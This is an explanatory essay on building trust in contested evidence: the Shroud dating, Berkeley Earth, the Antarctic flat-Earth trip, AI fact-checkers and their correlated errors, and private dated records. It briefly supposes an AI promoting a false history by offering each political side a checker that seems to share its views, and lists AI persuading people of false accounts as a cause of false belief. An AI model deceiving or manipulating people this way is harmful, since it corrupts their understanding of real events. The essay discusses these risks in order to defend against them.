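The Shroud of Turin is a linen cloth about 4.4 metres long that bears the image of a man with crucifixion wounds. Many people believe it wrapped the body of Jesus. In 1988 the Catholic Church allowed laboratories in Arizona, Oxford and Zurich to date it. Damon, Donahue and colleagues (1989), in *Radiocarbon Dating of the Shroud of Turin*, describe the test:

1. The team in Turin cut a strip of about 1 by 7 centimetres from the cloth while textile experts and scientists from the laboratories watched.
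2. The Archbishop of Turin and a British Museum scientist sealed pieces of the strip in numbered containers. Each laboratory received one piece and three control samples of roughly known age, including linen from an Egyptian mummy about 1,900 years old.
3. The laboratories cleaned their samples in several different ways, measured them and agreed not to compare results until the British Museum had them all.

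The dates for the controls matched their known ages. The combined date for the Shroud was AD 1260 to 1390, with at least 95% confidence, which fits its first known display in the 1350s. The mummy's linen was almost 1,300 radiocarbon years older than the Shroud. If the Shroud came from the time of Jesus, they would have been about the same age.

The test also had weaknesses. All the samples came from one spot, nobody filmed the sealing of the containers, and the laboratories could recognise the Shroud by its weave. The physicist Harry Gove, whose laboratory had developed the dating method, criticised the Church for dropping an earlier plan to use seven laboratories. With only three, nobody could have used statistics to tell whether one of them was wrong.

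But Gove (1990), in *Dating the Turin Shroud*, found the medieval radiocarbon date credible and answered the main objections. For modern contamination to make a first-century cloth look medieval, it would have had to make up 64% of the sample, and the Arizona sample he saw was nowhere near that dirty. A French monk accused the British Museum scientist of swapping the samples, but the museum had been unable to find another cloth with the same weave even for the controls. A Harvard physicist suggested that the resurrection had released neutrons, which created extra carbon-14. Gove pointed out that the neutrons would, by coincidence, have produced the date when the Shroud first appears in historical records.

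The result doesn't seem to have changed many believers' minds. The archbishop's scientific adviser said he had no scientific reason to doubt it, but added that even the law of gravity might turn out to be wrong. Ian Wilson, who had written two books about the Shroud, said the date might be wrong "until somebody can show me how the image was made". Corfield writes in *The enduring controversy of the Turin Shroud* that the test merely fuelled the dispute.

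The British Museum gave doubters another argument by keeping its raw data secret until 2017, when it released them after a legal request. Casabianca, Marinelli and colleagues (2019), in *Radiocarbon Dating of the Turin Shroud*, analysed the data, found that the laboratories' dates differed by more than their stated errors allowed, and called for a new test. The original paper had already reported only about a 5% chance of so much disagreement. However, the laboratories' averages differed by at most 104 years, while a first-century date would require an error of well over a thousand. Casabianca and colleagues acknowledge that every individual measurement gives a medieval date, but argue that the sample may not have been uniform. Testing samples from several parts of the cloth could have addressed this doubt.

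### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted earlier studies of global warming. He and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to reanalyse the temperature records. In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (2012), Muller explains how the team tested sceptics' main objections.

| Objection | Test |
|---|---|
| Cities are warmer than the countryside and distort the record | The team repeated the analysis with rural stations alone |
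| Earlier groups used fewer than a fifth of the available stations | It used nearly all of them |
| Many stations are badly sited or maintained | It analysed good and poor stations separately |
| Scientists adjust the data by hand | It automated the whole analysis |

None of these problems had much effect on the result. The land had warmed by about 1.4°C in 250 years, and earlier estimates of the rate of warming were right. Muller announced that he had changed his mind, first about whether the Earth was warming and then about whether humans were the cause. The team put its data and programs online so that others could check them.

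Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical blog, had long argued that poor stations distorted the record. He helped the team choose stations and promised to accept "whatever result they produce, even if it proves my premise wrong". In 2011 Muller told a congressional committee that early results agreed with previous studies. Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011) reports that Watts then highlighted a complaint that the project had sought publicity before peer review. That October he called the work "another rush to judgement" (thinc.blog, 2011). When Muller announced his second change of mind in 2012, Watts released a rival study.

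Judith Curry, a climate scientist on the team, accepted much of its work but disagreed with its method for identifying the cause of the warming, according to an account in TheBlaze (2012).

Skepticblog's *Adding to the Consensus on Global Warming* (2011) calls this kind of project a "consensus study", in which an independent group addresses earlier criticisms to reach a result everyone can accept. Payne (2012), in *BEST*, likewise describes the project's aim as answering sceptics' criticisms. Climate scientists were less impressed, and RealClimate (2012) noted that they had known the main conclusion for almost two decades. The project was useful mainly because its leader had been a doubter, and it had even accepted $150,000 from a foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. But nobody seems to have measured how many ordinary sceptics it convinced.

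### The Final Experiment

Many people who believe in a flat Earth picture the North Pole at the centre of a disc and Antarctica as a wall of ice around the edge, with the Sun circling above. If they were right, nobody in Antarctica could see the Sun for 24 hours straight. Will Duffy, a pastor from Colorado, spent three years organising a trip to test this, according to ScienceAlert.

In December 2024 four flat-Earthers and four people who accepted that the Earth is round flew to a camp in Antarctica. IFLScience reports that Duffy had promised to concede that the Earth was flat if they didn't see a 24-hour Sun. According to the encyclopedia article *The Final Experiment (expedition)*, he says he paid for four of the travellers, and the group streamed the Sun live for three days.

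The Sun didn't set. Jeran Campanella, a well-known flat-Earth video maker, admitted he had been wrong about it and that his model of the Earth no longer worked. The participants had agreed on what to look for but not fully on what it would mean. IFLScience reported soon afterwards that most of the flat-Earthers accepted the 24-hour Sun but didn't think it proved that the Earth is a sphere.

Some people who stayed at home rejected even the observation. According to FunFactz, a trivia website and not a strong source, they claimed that the footage came from the Arctic or a studio with a domed roof, or that someone had paid the travellers to lie. If so, the flat-Earthers on the trip lost some credibility with these doubters by reporting what they saw. Muller lost Watts's support in a similar way. People who trust a checker because he shares their doubts may stop trusting him when he no longer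 shares them.

### Agreeing on the test in advance

Agreeing on standards before the result is known can stop people from changing them afterwards. Suppose a flat-Earther says before the trip that if the Earth were flat, there would be only a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a 24-hour Sun. That chance is her *f*. If she then sees it, her odds against a flat Earth should rise by a factor of up to 100. If she had named no figure, she could decide afterwards that there had been a good chance of trickery, which would raise *f* and cancel most of the evidence's effect.

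Nobody can force her to keep the agreement, but onlookers will notice if she breaks it. Watts's promise didn't bind him, but it let others compare what he said before and after.

These cases suggest what an agreement should cover:

1. The doubters choose at least one of the checkers, and both sides say in advance that they will accept that person's findings.
2. Both sides write down what each possible result would mean, and whether preliminary results count.
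3. The checkers take samples from several places and set some aside for a later test.
4. They publish the raw data together with the result.

A check is also more convincing if other people can easily repeat it. Anyone with a computer and enough skill could rerun Berkeley Earth's analysis. But dating the Shroud again would require the Church's permission and destroy more of the cloth, and the trip to Antarctica reportedly cost $35,000 per person.

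Experiments offer limited support for letting doubters choose the checker. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 American adults to rate their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, before and after discussing them with chatbots that used either left-wing or right-wing news sources. Participants used both chatbots in one study and chose which to use in the other. Given the choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-wing chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-wing one.

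The chatbot's politics made little difference to its influence. When it correctly confirmed a true headline, trust rose by an average of 0.93 points in the first study and 1.09 in the second. The two studies used different people, so the larger rise in the second may not be due to having a choice. The one exception was in the first study. When a true headline was far from a person's own politics, a chatbot they saw as politically distant raised their trust in the headline less than a more moderate one did. The difference was small, but such a headline is the closest thing in the experiment to a genuine record that contradicts someone's beliefs.

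Letting people choose their own checker doesn't help if the checker is wrong. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point, roughly as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly confirmed a headline. An AI promoting a false history could therefore offer each side a checker that seemed to share its politics.

People also seem to trust a result more when different methods agree. The authors of *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*

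 watched 22 people check data-driven news articles with an AI tool and with manual tools. Twelve of them trusted the AI more when the two agreed, or less when the numbers differed. The AI tool was right in 44 of 45 verdicts, but one participant in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) stopped using it after an incorrect verdict early on.

### AI systems as checkers

AI can make checking evidence almost free, and it can confirm that genuine evidence is genuine, which many existing systems rarely do. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts on X that users had asked Grok to fact-check. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true. Community Notes, X's system for letting users write and rate corrections, can't display a note confirming that a post is accurate, yet users wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts. Grok's verdicts aren't always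 right, but the figures suggest that people often doubt true claims.

AI fact-checkers are still unreliable. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand report that on 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity, another AI system, 57.7% of the time. The human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a later comparison of 188 posts, cited by Wack and Warren, a version of Grok agreed with human fact-checkers at a rate within two percentage points of their agreement with each other. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also found that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

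Checking with a second AI system is an obvious safeguard, but if the two agree, they could both be right or both have made the same mistakes. In a sample that Wack and Warren tested, excluding posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve, Perplexity's verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of Grok's "false" ones.

Several studies have found that AI models often make the same mistakes:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that this was more common among more accurate models. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.
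- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors revealed nothing about another's, and 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly.

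A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two checkers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If *p* is that error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*<sup>2</sup> + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. That chance rises to 2.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and to 7.9% if the correlation is 0.77, at which point asking the second checker hardly helps. These figures are only an illustration, because the forecasting study measured errors in probabilities, not yes-or-no answers.

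Disagreement between two systems is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. People could also choose systems that tend to fail on different questions. A measure used in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) could help them do this. It counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong.

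It is safer still to ask an AI for evidence a person can inspect, such as a link to the original document. Only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link.

Human checks may also become less independent of AI. Li and Bakker note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that language models can combine evidence from many sources and draft explanations at scale. Indicator reports that automated writers' share of the Community Notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. If Grok and a Community Note agree, AI may have written both.

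### Track records and fast crises

People could learn which AI checkers to trust by seeing how often they are right, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have suggested that AI systems could earn trust by building up a strong track record. *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this idea in the context of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might compress a century of progress into a decade. The essay uses "epistemic collapse" to mean a general breakdown in how humanity decides what is true. It objects that people in such a crisis wouldn't have time to wait for a track record, and that even a perfect one might not convince people whose whole view of the world was falling apart.

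A reader replied that people could still examine an AI's reasoning and sources, even if doing so was painstaking. The essay's author later called some of its language overly dramatic and expressed 30% confidence in its specific arguments, but 70% confidence that some form of epistemic collapse would happen in an intelligence explosion. In March 2026 the author added that proposed AI tools to help groups reason could probably prevent such a collapse, if society adopted them.

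The objection about time is strong. To be about 95% confident that a checker is wrong less than 1% of the time, people would need to see it answer 300 questions in a row correctly. If they could settle one suitable dispute a week, that would take almost six years. They could test it on old disputes instead, but it might have learned those answers in training. A good record on ordinary questions also wouldn't rule out the possibility that the AI would lie about one particular question.

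Fact-checkers already have to verify wartime claims within hours. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how X users turned to Grok to check claims during that war, although it wasn't mainly designed for fact-checking. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that when war with Iran broke out again in February 2026, there was far more manipulated content than before and it spread much further. Opposing groups would therefore do better to choose their checkers and agree on procedures before a crisis.

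### Checking one's own memory

A private record could help someone whose own memory is in dispute. Suppose a woman sees soldiers fire on a crowd:

1. That evening, before reading the news or discussing it, she writes down what she saw, and notes separately what other people told her.
2. She adds a long random number to the file, so that nobody can work out what she wrote by hashing likely entries, and then timestamps it.
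3. She keeps the file and the proof on a device that isn't connected to the internet, and a handwritten copy somewhere else.
4. Years later, if a chatbot tells her that the crowd fired first, she reads her own account before deciding what she remembers.

A doubter has more reason to trust a record she wrote by hand than an archive run by strangers, because she recognises her handwriting and knows how she made the record. It would also help with personal details, which news reports can't correct. Agreement between several witnesses is better evidence if they write separate accounts before talking to each other.

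But her account may contain mistakes, and she could lose it or come to believe that she had been confused that evening. The experiment in which genuine police footage protected people's memories suggests that such records can help, but it didn't test whether people trust their own old notes over a persuasive AI.

### Matching defences to causes of distrust

| Cause of distrust or false belief | Defence | Remaining gap |
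|---|---|---|
| People think anyone could have forged the evidence | Early timestamps, and a rule like the proposed court test that objectors must give a specific reason | An AI can invent specific reasons faster than people can answer them |
| People think someone has broken the cryptography | Several hash functions, renewed timestamps and printed copies | Nobody can rule out a secret break before the renewal |
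| People distrust the checkers | Checkers the doubters choose, and a test both sides agree on in advance | Doubters may turn against a checker who reports an unwelcome result |
| People have false memories | Private dated records from the time | Few people keep them, and they may contain mistakes |
| An AI has persuaded people of a false account | Corrective conversations with another AI, with links to original records | The second AI may share the first one's errors, and people may not consult it |
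| Fabricated sources agree with each other | Tracing each report to its origin and using separate samples and methods | A hidden common author may be hard to find |
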